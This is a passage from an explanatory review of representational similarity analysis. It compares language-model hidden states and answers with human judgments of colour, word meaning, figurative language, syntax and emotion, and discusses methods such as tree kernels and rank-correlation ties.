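| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (screen colour values) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| 257 people with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations but very different matching rates. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 captures human colour similarity in much finer detail than CIELAB does, and that the model isn't simply computing distances in a standard colour space.

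CIELAB could describe colour well and still have a low matching rate, because colours form something close to a wheel, which looks almost the same after a turn or a reflection. A modest mismatch in the distances can therefore make a rotated matching fit slightly better than the correct one, which makes nearly every individual match wrong. The method also uses the sizes of the distances. GPT-4 answered on the same 0–7 scale as people, whereas CIELAB distances have no such upper limit. This may have put CIELAB at a disadvantage that a rank correlation would remove.

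These human ratings correlate with CIELAB at only 0.71, so even a network that reproduced them perfectly would score well below 1 against CIELAB in the 2021 study.

### Colour in the layers of later models

Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's activations, so they could not say whether its internal representation of colour resembles people's. Two studies from 2026 examined the layers of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading systems.

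In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models short prompts containing hex codes. They took the last token's vector at every layer and used Spearman's correlation to compare the cosine distances between these vectors with human similarity data. For colour, the match was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early-middle layers and then declined. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, it briefly rose again before falling. At the layer where the match peaked in Llama-3-8B, a two-dimensional map of the distances showed a colour wheel. Pitch formed an arc in the middle layers, while taste had lower correlations that varied more from layer to layer.

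*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", and averaged the vectors over all tokens. It mainly compared geometries using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares centred similarity matrices and has a maximum of 1. CKA with CIELAB stayed below about 0.2 for the full sets of descriptions. In random samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers of five text-only models scored 0.20–0.26 and the final layers 0.08–0.17.

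In three of those five models, the best layer was layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the network has processed them. Singh and Chopra found the peak in later layers, but much of the difference comes from the inputs. At layer 0, the last token of a hex code contains only the code's final characters, so several layers have to combine the characters before the vector can represent a colour. A description such as "dark green" already contains the word "green". The layer where colour geometry peaks therefore depends on how the researcher presents the colours.

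Shared words probably account for part of the match too. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar averaged vectors because both include "green", and they also name fairly similar colours. Descriptions with a basic colour term such as "red" had peak scores of 0.31–0.41, compared with 0.07–0.10 for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, also found that the match holds for plain one-word names but drops considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions.

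Colour also shows the gap between geometry and linear probes. A probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B told warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy, despite the low CKA scores. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers closer to CIELAB do better on colour tasks, and in one model CKA and accuracy correlated at 0.70 across layers. But only 15 of the 120 such correlations they tested were significant, and about six would be expected by chance.

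The whole vector may be the wrong thing to compare with a colour space. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took vectors for colour names from an OpenAI text-embedding model and reduced them from 3,072 dimensions to three. The colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the researchers considered it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop match differences in hue. The dimensions they left out also had clear structure, which suggests that similarity between colour words involves much more than hue.

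Training on images doesn't necessarily remove the influence of language. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes models that process both images and text, and these also arrange hues in a loop. The hues that English speakers call green lie unusually close together on the loop, so the distances between hues partly follow the boundaries of colour words.

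## Word meaning: language models compared with human associations and ratings

Most words have no equivalent of CIELAB, so the reference must come from people's responses. Researchers can ask people to rate how similar two words are, to say the first words that come to mind, or to list or rate a word's properties. Each task can produce a different matrix. For the model, researchers can use either the activation vectors in its layers, often called hidden states, or its answers to the same questions.

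### Similarity and association

Two words can be closely associated without being similar. "Cat" is associated with "meow" but is more similar to "rat", which also names an animal. SimLex-999, a set of human ratings for 999 word pairs, separates similarity from association, while MTurk-771, another set of ratings, mainly measures relatedness.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states with both sets. Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only to predict the next token. They showed it some descriptions, each followed by its matching word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the vector from the next-to-last layer when the model was about to produce the word. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

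The table shows Spearman correlations between the human ratings and vector similarity. For LLaMA3-70B, the researchers calculated that similarity in two ways.

| Vectors | Similarity (SimLex-999) | Relatedness (MTurk-771) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, rank correlation of vectors | 0.771 | 0.755 |
| LLaMA3-70B, cosine | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| FastText | 0.464 | 0.753 |

FastText matches the far larger model on relatedness but does much worse on similarity. It learns its vectors from patterns of word use, so they reflect that "cat" and "meow" appear in the same texts. A model can therefore agree closely with human relatedness ratings by capturing association alone, and only the similarity ratings separate it from the larger model.

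Neither set covers every pair of concepts. SimLex-999 covers 999 of the 527,878 possible pairs among its 1,028 concepts. The odd-one-out judgments from THINGS cover the possible pairs more evenly. LLaMA3-70B's vectors predicted 52.4% of these human choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText and a ceiling of 67.7%. The image network SigLIP reached 44.2% on THINGS triplets before it was trained on human judgments, so a model trained only on text can match these picture-based choices fairly well. LLaMA3-70B failed most often when people's choices depended on colour, followed by texture and shape.

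People don't always group words by category. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which most people matched cat with meow and dryer with lint, while the language models matched cat with rat and dryer with dishwasher. These examples are too few to establish a general difference, but they show that a model can score lower because it follows categories more strictly than people do.

Models can also be compared with human ratings of typicality, such as how much more typical a bird a robin is than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared these ratings with how close each item's vector lies to the centre of its category, and found only modest Spearman correlations for most models. As with colour terms, a model can match human judgements about broad groups without matching them within each group.

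### Stability across contexts and models

Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare models with one another and with themselves under different prompts, not with people. They calculated a similarity matrix for the 1,854 THINGS concepts using LLaMA3-70B's hidden states, and repeated this with different numbers of example descriptions in the prompt. They used Spearman's correlation to measure both the similarity of two vectors and the agreement of two matrices. The correlation with the matrix for 120 examples was 0.80 for one example and 0.97 for 24 examples. Cosine similarity between vectors gave nearly the same pattern (0.76 and 0.96).

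Once the prompt contains enough other concepts, the arrangement therefore depends little on which ones they are. Some stability is expected, because the descriptions of the concepts stayed the same.

The researchers also compared LLaMA3-70B with dozens of other open models. Models whose matrices were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to be better at finding the right word for a description (Spearman 0.87) and to have higher average scores on language and reasoning tests (0.83). Larger models with more training data also tended to be closer, so size and data could explain much of this relationship. Models trained on similar text could converge on an arrangement that people do not share, so convergence alone is not evidence of human-like meaning.

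### From associations to a matrix

Association norms record what people say when they see a cue word. The English Small World of Words norms cover over 12,000 cues. Counting the responses gives a table with one row per cue and one column per response. Two cues count as similar if they evoke the same responses, even if neither evokes the other.

Some responses are common for almost any cue, which can make unrelated cues look similar. Suppose people respond to both cat and dog with "pet" four times and "toy" six times, and to both car and truck with "wheels" four times and "toy" six times. The cosine similarity between the rows for cat and car is then 0.69, entirely because of "toy". To correct for this, analysts often replace each count with a weight called positive pointwise mutual information:

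weight = max(0, log(p / q))

Here p is the response's share of the responses to that cue, and q is its share of the responses to all cues. "Toy" makes up 60% of the responses both to the cue and overall, so its weight is log 1 = 0. "Pet" makes up 40% of the responses to cat but 20% overall, so its weight is log 2. The similarity of cat and car falls to 0, and the similarity of cat and dog stays at 1.

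Researchers can compare the resulting matrix with a language model's hidden states. They can also give the model the same association task. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of people and models on this task, in which people's responses were considerably more diverse. Yet relatedness scores calculated from human and model associations matched human judgments almost equally well. The results again depend on the test. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), human associations predicted ratings of words' emotional meaning and concreteness better than the models' associations did.

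### A model's answers and its own hidden states

Psychologists use word associations to infer how meanings are arranged in the mind, which they cannot observe directly. In a language model, researchers can check this inference against the hidden states. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Associations to Activations* for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using each model's own associations rather than human norms.

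The vocabulary was 5,000 frequent English nouns, and each model did two tasks:

- In free association, the model gave five words for a cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue.
- In forced choice, the model saw a cue with 16 candidate nouns and picked the two most similar or related. Over 313 trials, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate.

The researchers turned both sets of answers into matrices with the weighting described above. For the hidden states, they used the cosine similarity of the nouns' vectors at every layer except layer 0. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two matrices on a random sample of 500,000 of the about 12.5 million word pairs.

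The researchers also compared the hidden states with FastText, with BERT and with a consensus matrix, which averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models. The table shows the mean correlations over all models and layers. For the natural sentences, the researchers took 50 web sentences per noun and averaged the noun's vectors. The fixed prompts were the instructions for the two tasks and the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"

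| Reference | All inputs | Natural sentences | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

These are averages over layers, so they avoid the inflation from reporting only the best layer. A model's hidden states resembled those of other models far more than they resembled its own answers. But the comparison favors the consensus among models, because the researchers extracted all the hidden states with the same kind of input.

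The gap between the two tasks probably comes more from the data they produce than from how the model processes each task. In forced choice, a cue collects about 626 picks, an eighth of the vocabulary, so the data include many weakly related words. In free association, a model gave only about 22 different responses per cue on average, drawn from an open vocabulary. Two cues often share few or no responses, so many similarities are near 0 and give little information about which of two distant pairs is farther apart.

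The overlap between nearest neighbours supports this explanation. Among each noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states, 20% were also among the five nearest by forced choice and 18% by free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29%, while the overlap for free association was highest with five. Free association captures close relationships about as well as forced choice, but it misses much of the wider arrangement. If the same applies to people, a low correlation between human association norms and a model's layers is weak evidence that people and the model organise meaning differently.

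The answers only slightly improved predictions based on the other models. Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression and used it to predict hidden-state similarities for nouns left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance on average, and adding both kinds of answers raised this to 58.7%. Forced-choice answers differ between models, since a classifier could identify with 99.96% accuracy which of the eight models had produced them. These differences may reflect how the models tend to answer as much as how their hidden states are arranged.

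### Layers and word frequency

The best-matching layer depended on the input. The match with forced choice peaked about 30% of the way through the network with fixed prompts and about 72% with natural sentences. These models process text from left to right, so only the text before a noun can influence its vector. That text is the same for every noun in the question about a word's meaning but differs in natural sentences, where averaging over 50 sentences also mixes topics and senses.

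Two matrices can correlate because of word frequency rather than meaning, if common words lie close together in both and so do rare words. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by comparing nouns only with others of similar frequency. The correlation between forced choice and hidden states was 0.37 for the least frequent third, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most frequent third. It was 0.43 overall, so differences in frequency probably account for little of the agreement. The correlation may be higher for common nouns because answers about them are more reliable.

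The vectors in a language model often all point in roughly the same direction, and this shared direction can dominate the cosine similarity between them. The researchers therefore subtracted the average vector in each layer. Without this step, the regression with both kinds of answers explained 50.3% of the variance instead of 58.7%.

### Rating properties and naming them

The difference between open and constrained tasks also appears in comparisons of models' answers with people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models two tasks that people had done in earlier studies. In the generation task, the models named four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, internal states and emotions, social properties, and verbal associations.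 In the rating task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or social interaction.

To compare the tasks fairly, the researchers used the 93 nouns common to both and the three categories other than verbal associations. For each category, they first correlated the models' values with people's across the nouns. For RSA, they calculated the distance between every two nouns from their values in all three categories, then correlated the human and model distance matrices. They do not specify the distance measure or the type of correlation used for the matrices. The table shows averages over the 21 models.

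| Comparison | Rating | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Values by category, Pearson | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Values by category, Spearman | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| RSA | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Human ceiling for the Pearson row | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The human ceilings strengthen the contrast, because people's generated properties were more consistent than their ratings. There is no ceiling for the RSA scores, so it is unclear how much of the gap in that row comes from noise.

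Averages can hide such a mismatch. In the generation task, the models' overall shares of sensory and social properties were close to people's, but the models often assigned these properties to different words than people did. The table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for the share of properties that concern internal states.

| | panic | grief | law | trade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
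| People | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 |

The two rows contain the same four numbers, so they have the same average and spread, but their Pearson correlation across the words is −0.01. People's answers place panic near grief and law near trade, while the model's place panic near law and grief near trade. Of the 15 pairs of distances, 5 are concordant and 10 are discordant, so tau is −0.33.

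On average, verbal associations made up 26% of the properties people gave but 45–48% of those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% for people and 8–14% for these models. The extra verbal associations would not by themselves explain the low RSA score. If they displaced the same fraction of the other properties for every noun, all the distances would shrink by the same factor without changing their order.

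The human data for the generation task came from a German study, and the models received English translations, which may have lowered their scores. But translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between models and humans, because the gap also appeared in a replication of a second study with English instructions. In that replication, the best model's average correlation by category was 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92. Asking for more properties, changing the prompt or using human coders did not close the gap.

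Larger models were better at rating properties but not at generating them. From the 4-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the average correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.71, while the correlation for generated properties fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The rating question specifies which property to consider, so a model can have the relevant information but not use it as people do when the question is open-ended.

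### Figurative language

Ratings can agree on average while the arrangement of individual items agrees less well. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, using 240 sentences in six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang (such as "This food is gas"). Half were altered versions that lacked the intended feature, such as "The gas is food". The researchers asked 40 questions about each sentence, such as how sarcastic or concerning it was, with answers from 1 to 10. The human ratings came from 211 students, who each rated about 32 sentences.

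To measure agreement on ratings, the researchers averaged the answers to each question over the sentences in a category, then calculated the Pearson correlation between people and models across the 40 questions. For RSA, they calculated the Euclidean distance between every two sentences from their 40 ratings and correlated the distances between people and models, but they didn't name the type of correlation. Both measures use the answers rather than hidden states. The second prompt differed from the first mainly by including a request for a one-sentence justification and a strict instruction to give a number from 1 to 10.

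| Model | Ratings, first prompt | RSA, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Most models scored lower on RSA, which Bollepally and colleagues interpret as a difference in underlying representations. Averaging could produce the same pattern, because the agreement on ratings uses averages over many sentences, which cancel much of the noise, while RSA depends on the ratings of individual sentences. The matrices are also only indirect evidence about a model's internal arrangement, since they come from its answers. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, even the more informative of the two tasks correlated with the hidden states at only 0.43.

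Llama's scores show that RSA can also be higher than agreement on ratings. This can happen because a model that gives every sentence two extra points on one question changes its average ratings but not the distances between sentences. Llama's RSA score fell from 0.49 to 0.19 with the second prompt, so the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model.

The size of the gap between GPT-4 and people depends on the human baseline, which the researchers estimated by splitting the participants into two random groups. They report two ranges for the agreement between these groups in their RSA results, 0.95–1.00 and 0.75–0.85. With the second prompt, GPT-4 scored about 0.60–0.85 on the unaltered sentences, depending on the category, which is well below the first range but overlaps the second.

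The models generally matched people best on conventional and emotional sentences, and less well on idioms, humour and slang. Three Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement with size. The largest had the highest RSA score for sarcasm (0.71), but the score for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. The models belong to different generations of Gemma, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

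## Grammar and designed categories: references written down by the researcher

A reference matrix can also come from a theory instead of measurements. Studies of grammar often use theory because most people can rate how similar two words are in meaning but have little practice judging how similar two sentences are in structure.

The simplest design is a category scheme, with a dissimilarity of 0 within a class and 1 between classes. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) uses such a scheme to test whether BERT groups pairs of concepts by the relation between them, so that wheel-car and finger-hand would both be part-whole pairs. If the items have several attributes, the researcher can count the attributes that two items share, so that a red circle has a similarity of 1 to a red square and 2 to another red circle. For a numerical property, the dissimilarity can be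 the difference between the two values.

A designed matrix has no measurement noise, but the same property can give quite different matrices depending on how the researcher expresses it. The most common English word and the third most common are 2 apart by frequency rank, but 2.3 billion apart by raw count in one large collection of web text.

### Counting shared tree fragments

Two sentences can share part of their grammatical structure, so comparing them requires a finer measure than whether they belong to the same class. A syntax tree shows how a sentence divides into phrases and words. The noun phrase "the apple", for example, splits into a determiner ("the") and a noun ("apple"). *Convolution Kernels for Natural Language* (Collins and Duffy, 2001) introduced a tree kernel, which measures the similarity of two trees by the fragments they share.

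A fragment is a connected piece of the tree that keeps either all or none of the branches directly below each node. "The apple" has six fragments. Two are the single words with their word classes. The other four contain the split into determiner and noun, with both words filled in, only the first, only the second, or neither.

A recursive formula counts shared fragments without listing them. For a node in each tree, C is 0 if the two nodes split differently. If they split in the same way, C is λ when they lead directly to a word, and otherwise

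C = λ × (1 + C₁) × (1 + C₂) × …

where C₁, C₂ and so on are the values for the matching branches. Adding C over all pairs of nodes gives K. The normalised similarity of trees S and T is

K(S, T) / √(K(S, S) × K(T, T))

With λ = 1, K is the number of shared fragments. "The apple" and "the pear" have six fragments each and share three, so their similarity is 0.50. A smaller λ gives large fragments less weight, and λ = 0.5 raises the similarity to 0.59.

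Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used this kernel to compare neural networks with syntax. A linear probe can predict a number or a class, but predicting a whole tree would take a much more complex model. RSA needs only a similarity for each pair of trees. For English, Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every word with the same placeholder, so that only structure counted. "The apple" and "the pear" then have identical trees. "The red apple" shares only two fragments with them, because its noun phrase splits into three parts, so its similarity to either is 0.25 with λ = 1 or 0.38 with λ = 0.5.

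### A test on arithmetic

Chrupała and Alishahi first tried the method on a language they had designed. Its sentences are additions and subtractions modulo 10, such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), which equals 8. They trained three small recurrent networks to read an expression one symbol at a time. One learned to compute the expression's value, another to give the depth of its syntax tree, and the third to rewrite it with each operator in front, so that (6+2) becomes (+62).

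They computed cosine distances between the networks' final states for 2,000 new expressions. The reference distances between two expressions were the difference in their values, the difference in their depths, and 1 minus their tree kernel. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the cosine distances and each reference, with λ = 0.5 for the tree kernel.

| Network | Value | Depth | Trees | Trees, with regression |
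|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

As expected, each of the first two trained networks scored highest in RSA on the property it had learned, and the network that had to reproduce the structure matched the trees best.

The last column comes from a variant that works more like a probe. It describes each expression by its similarity to 200 reference expressions, once in the network and once in the tree kernel. A regression then predicts the tree similarities from the network similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values for held-out expressions. The network trained on value scored 0.61, but the untrained network scored 0.63, so the first score is not evidence that training taught the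 network syntax.

Chrupała and Alishahi attribute the untrained network's odd score of −0.33 to a difference in the overall level of similarity, since most pairs are dissimilar according to the kernel but similar in the network. But Pearson correlation is unaffected by such a difference, so pairs with more similar trees must also tend to be farther apart in the network. This may be due to length, because long expressions share a small proportion of their fragments, yet many end in a run of closing brackets, which could give them similar final states.

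Whatever the cause, zero is the wrong baseline here, so Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the untrained network's score. This raises the measured effect of training on the rewriting network from 0.53 to 0.86. They advise against doing this with the regression scores, because trained and untrained networks may allow the same prediction for completely different reasons.

### English sentences

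For English, Chrupała and Alishahi used 2,002 sentences from web texts whose syntax trees linguists had annotated by hand. They compared the large version of BERT with InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and with plain word counts. Each BERT score in the table is the best from any of its 24 layers. All scores are Pearson correlations with the tree kernel.

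| Sentence vectors | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | Regression, λ = 0.5 | Regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| BERT, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Word counts don't record word order, so their 0.18 probably reflects sentence length and words such as "the" and "which" that go with certain structures. InferSent also scored most of its 0.30 before training. The stricter kernel gives lower scores but better evidence, since the baselines drop to about zero or below and only the trained networks stay clearly positive. The choice of layer can't explain BERT's advantage over its untrained version, because the layer was chosen from 24 in both cases.

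In the trained BERT, agreement with syntax peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the score and on λ, and then declined. The last layer scored 0.16 with λ = 0.5, about the same as word counts did.

Pooling affects these scores too. Chrupała and Alishahi used BERT's vector for a marker at the start of the sentence. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares different sentences built on the same template of word classes. When the vectors of all tokens were joined end to end, these sentences had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer of a language model. Averaging the token vectors, which blurs their order, lowered the similarity in every layer.

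### Following one hypothesis through training

A designed matrix stays the same while a network learns, so researchers can use it to track when a structure appears. In a language model, the simplest place to look is the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, two open models, these embeddings came to match matrices for meaning and grammar early in training.

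Pythia's correlations with parts of speech, Wiktionary's grammatical tags and verb classes all peaked early and then settled at a lower level. Its correlation with a matrix that combined parts of speech and the tags was stronger than any of these three and rose more steadily. OLMo differed in that its correlation with parts of speech kept rising. By the end of training, Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity and at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness. The two correlations were much closer for the older GloVe word vectors (0.59 and 0.50).

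Frequency had a slower effect. Agreement with differences in frequency rank rose throughout training, while agreement with differences in raw counts fluctuated. Frequent words also reached their final arrangement sooner, and only the hundred most common words lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. Function words such as "the" settled earlier than nouns and verbs, but they are also more frequent, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of grammar from that of frequency.

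A network can keep changing after its curve flattens. Pythia's grammatical correlations settled at about 15% of training, but its embeddings continued to move well after that. The pairs that drew closest together in this later period were mostly rare nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos". There are too few of these pairs to affect a correlation over the whole matrix much.

Comparing a network with two references during training can also rule out an explanation. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) compares a network's states with a graded reference for position and a reference that sorts directions into four classes. After 10,000 training steps, the Spearman correlation was 0.229 for position and 0.051 for direction. The study attributes the gap to the coarseness of the direction matrix,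 but the network more likely learned to represent position much more strongly than direction. The matrix was just as coarse after 5,000 steps, when the scores were 0.073 and 0.074. Coarseness also limits the correlation to about 0.75 if the four directions are equally common, far above any of these scores.

### Shared attributes or labels only

Nobody knows the full structure that a network could learn from natural language. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) therefore trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three invented languages.

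They wanted to resolve a conflict between theory and observation. When a network trains for long enough to sort items into equally common classes, the theory of neural collapse predicts that all items in a class end up with the same last-layer vector and all classes end up equally far apart. Language models are in a similar situation, because a long passage of text is nearly always unique and has only one next word. Their representations should therefore reflect only that word, yet they clearly also reflect similarities in meaning.

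In the simplest language, each input names a colour and a shape, and the network must predict a label such as "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, with 100 inputs each. Every input also has its own ID number, and the colours and shapes come in variants such as "dark red", so the network never receives the attribute "red" directly. The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

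Zhao and colleagues used Pearson correlation to compare the inner products of the last-layer vectors with two matrices. The semantic matrix counts the attributes each pair shares (0, 1 or 2). The label-only matrix gives 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to all others. Correlation with the semantic matrix rose early, to nearly 1 in some networks, and then fell. Correlation with the label-only matrix rose later, as the theory predicts. The largest networks showed both phases most strongly, so a shortage of units does not explain the semantic phase.

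The two matrices correlate at 0.71 because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. A completely collapsed network would therefore still score 0.71 on the semantic matrix. The early scores near 1 are too high to come from labels alone, but a score of 0.6 or 0.7 would be ambiguous.

Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the same-label pairs. The label-only matrix gives all the remaining pairs the same value, so any correlation with the semantic matrix must come from shared attributes. This correlation also rose early and weakened later.

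The same sequence appeared in the two more complex languages. In one, each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object. The classes of the subject and verb together determine the class of the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. In the other, the position of words in a tree determines which earlier word sets the class of the last word. The semantic structure faded less in this second language, especially in networks with only 8 or 16 units per layer.

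A simplified model without attention suggests why shared attributes come first. Let B be a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each label, containing 1 where the label has the attribute. BᵀB then counts the attributes that two labels share. Zhao and colleagues prove that, from a nearly balanced start, the first training step moves the representations approximately in proportion to

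W(I + m BᵀB)

where m is the number of inputs per label, I is the identity matrix and W subtracts the average over labels. With 100 inputs per label, the shared attributes dominate, because every red input adjusts the same weights for "red" while each ID appears only once. They also prove that if training reaches the best possible solution, any two of K labels have a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −1/7 for eight labels.

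These networks were trained on the same data up to 10,000 times, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. The experiments show that semantic structure can arise without help from the labels, but they don't show that large language models pass through the same phases.

### When ties decide which hypothesis wins

Designed matrices contain many ties, and the semantic and label-only matrices contain different numbers of them, so the choice of comparator can determine which matrix fits a network better. Suppose a network is partway through collapse on the colour-shape language, and same-label pairs are always the most similar. Among the other pairs, one that shares an attribute is more similar than one that shares none in 60% of comparisons, so some semantic structure remains.

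| Comparator | Semantic matrix | Label-only matrix |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| rho-a | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| tau-b | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Tau-b and Spearman tend to give the label-only matrix a higher score because that matrix leaves the hard comparisons tied. The semantic matrix would score higher under tau-b only if the network got at least about 69% of those comparisons right. Nili and colleagues consider Spearman a good alternative to tau-a when no model predicts ties, but designed matrices usually do.

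Tau-a also has a weakness in this comparison, because correctly predicting equal distances does not raise the score. If the network has collapsed completely and tiny random differences order the different-label pairs, the label-only and semantic matrices both get a tau-a of 0.22, even though the label-only hypothesis is exactly right. The Pearson correlation for the collapsed network is about 1 with the label-only matrix and 0.71 with the semantic one. Pearson was therefore a reasonable choice for Zhao and colleagues, despite Kriegeskorte's warning about its bias towards simplified models.

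The risk is much smaller when a study uses a single reference matrix, as Chrupała and Alishahi mostly did. Their tree kernel is also graded, so it has fewer ties than a class matrix. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* uses Spearman with a class matrix, but it uses the same labels for every layer and version of BERT. Comparing the heights of Pythia's curves for grammar and meaning is riskier, because their reference matrices have different numbers of tied pairs.

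If one hypothesis adds predictions to another, as the semantic matrix does here, it is cleanest to test only the added predictions. Without the same-label pairs, the partly collapsed network has a tau-a of 0.10 and a tau-b of 0.14 with the semantic matrix, and a fully collapsed one would score about 0 on both.

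## Emotion concepts compared with valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions with two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Fear and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant, but fear is high in arousal and sadness is low. Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle, with valence and arousal as the axes.

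Some of the evidence for these dimensions comes from similarity judgments, a kind of data that RSA uses. *The Emotional Facet of Subjective and Neural Indices of Similarity* reviews studies in which people sorted emotional words or faces by similarity or rated their similarity. Multidimensional scaling of these judgments typically produces the circle, although participants did not explicitly use either dimension.

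Each emotion word's two coordinates come from human norms. Researchers ask many people to rate the word on both scales and average the answers. Russell and Mehrabian's norms from 1977 cover 151 emotion terms rated by 300 people, and the more recent NRC-VAD lexicon covers 44,728 English words. The table shows invented coordinates on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| joyful | 0.8 | 0.5 |
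| calm | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| afraid | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| sad | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The straight-line distances between these points form a reference matrix. Joyful and calm are 1.00 apart, and joyful and sad are 1.70 apart.

The choice of axes is partly a convention. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes another version of the circumplex, with axes rotated by 45 degrees. One axis runs from excited to sluggish and the other from distressed to relaxed. Both versions arrange the emotions in the same way, so the distances between emotions are the same.

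### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company, Anthropic. They derived a vector for each of 171 emotion words in four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who experiences it.
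2. The researchers recorded the activations in each layer as the model processed the stories. They averaged over tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average of all emotions.
4. They removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral texts, since these probably reflect something other than emotion.

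They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Russell and Mehrabian's norms include 45 of the 171 emotions. Across these 45, the first component correlated with valence (Pearson r = 0.81) and the second with arousal (r = 0.66). These results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

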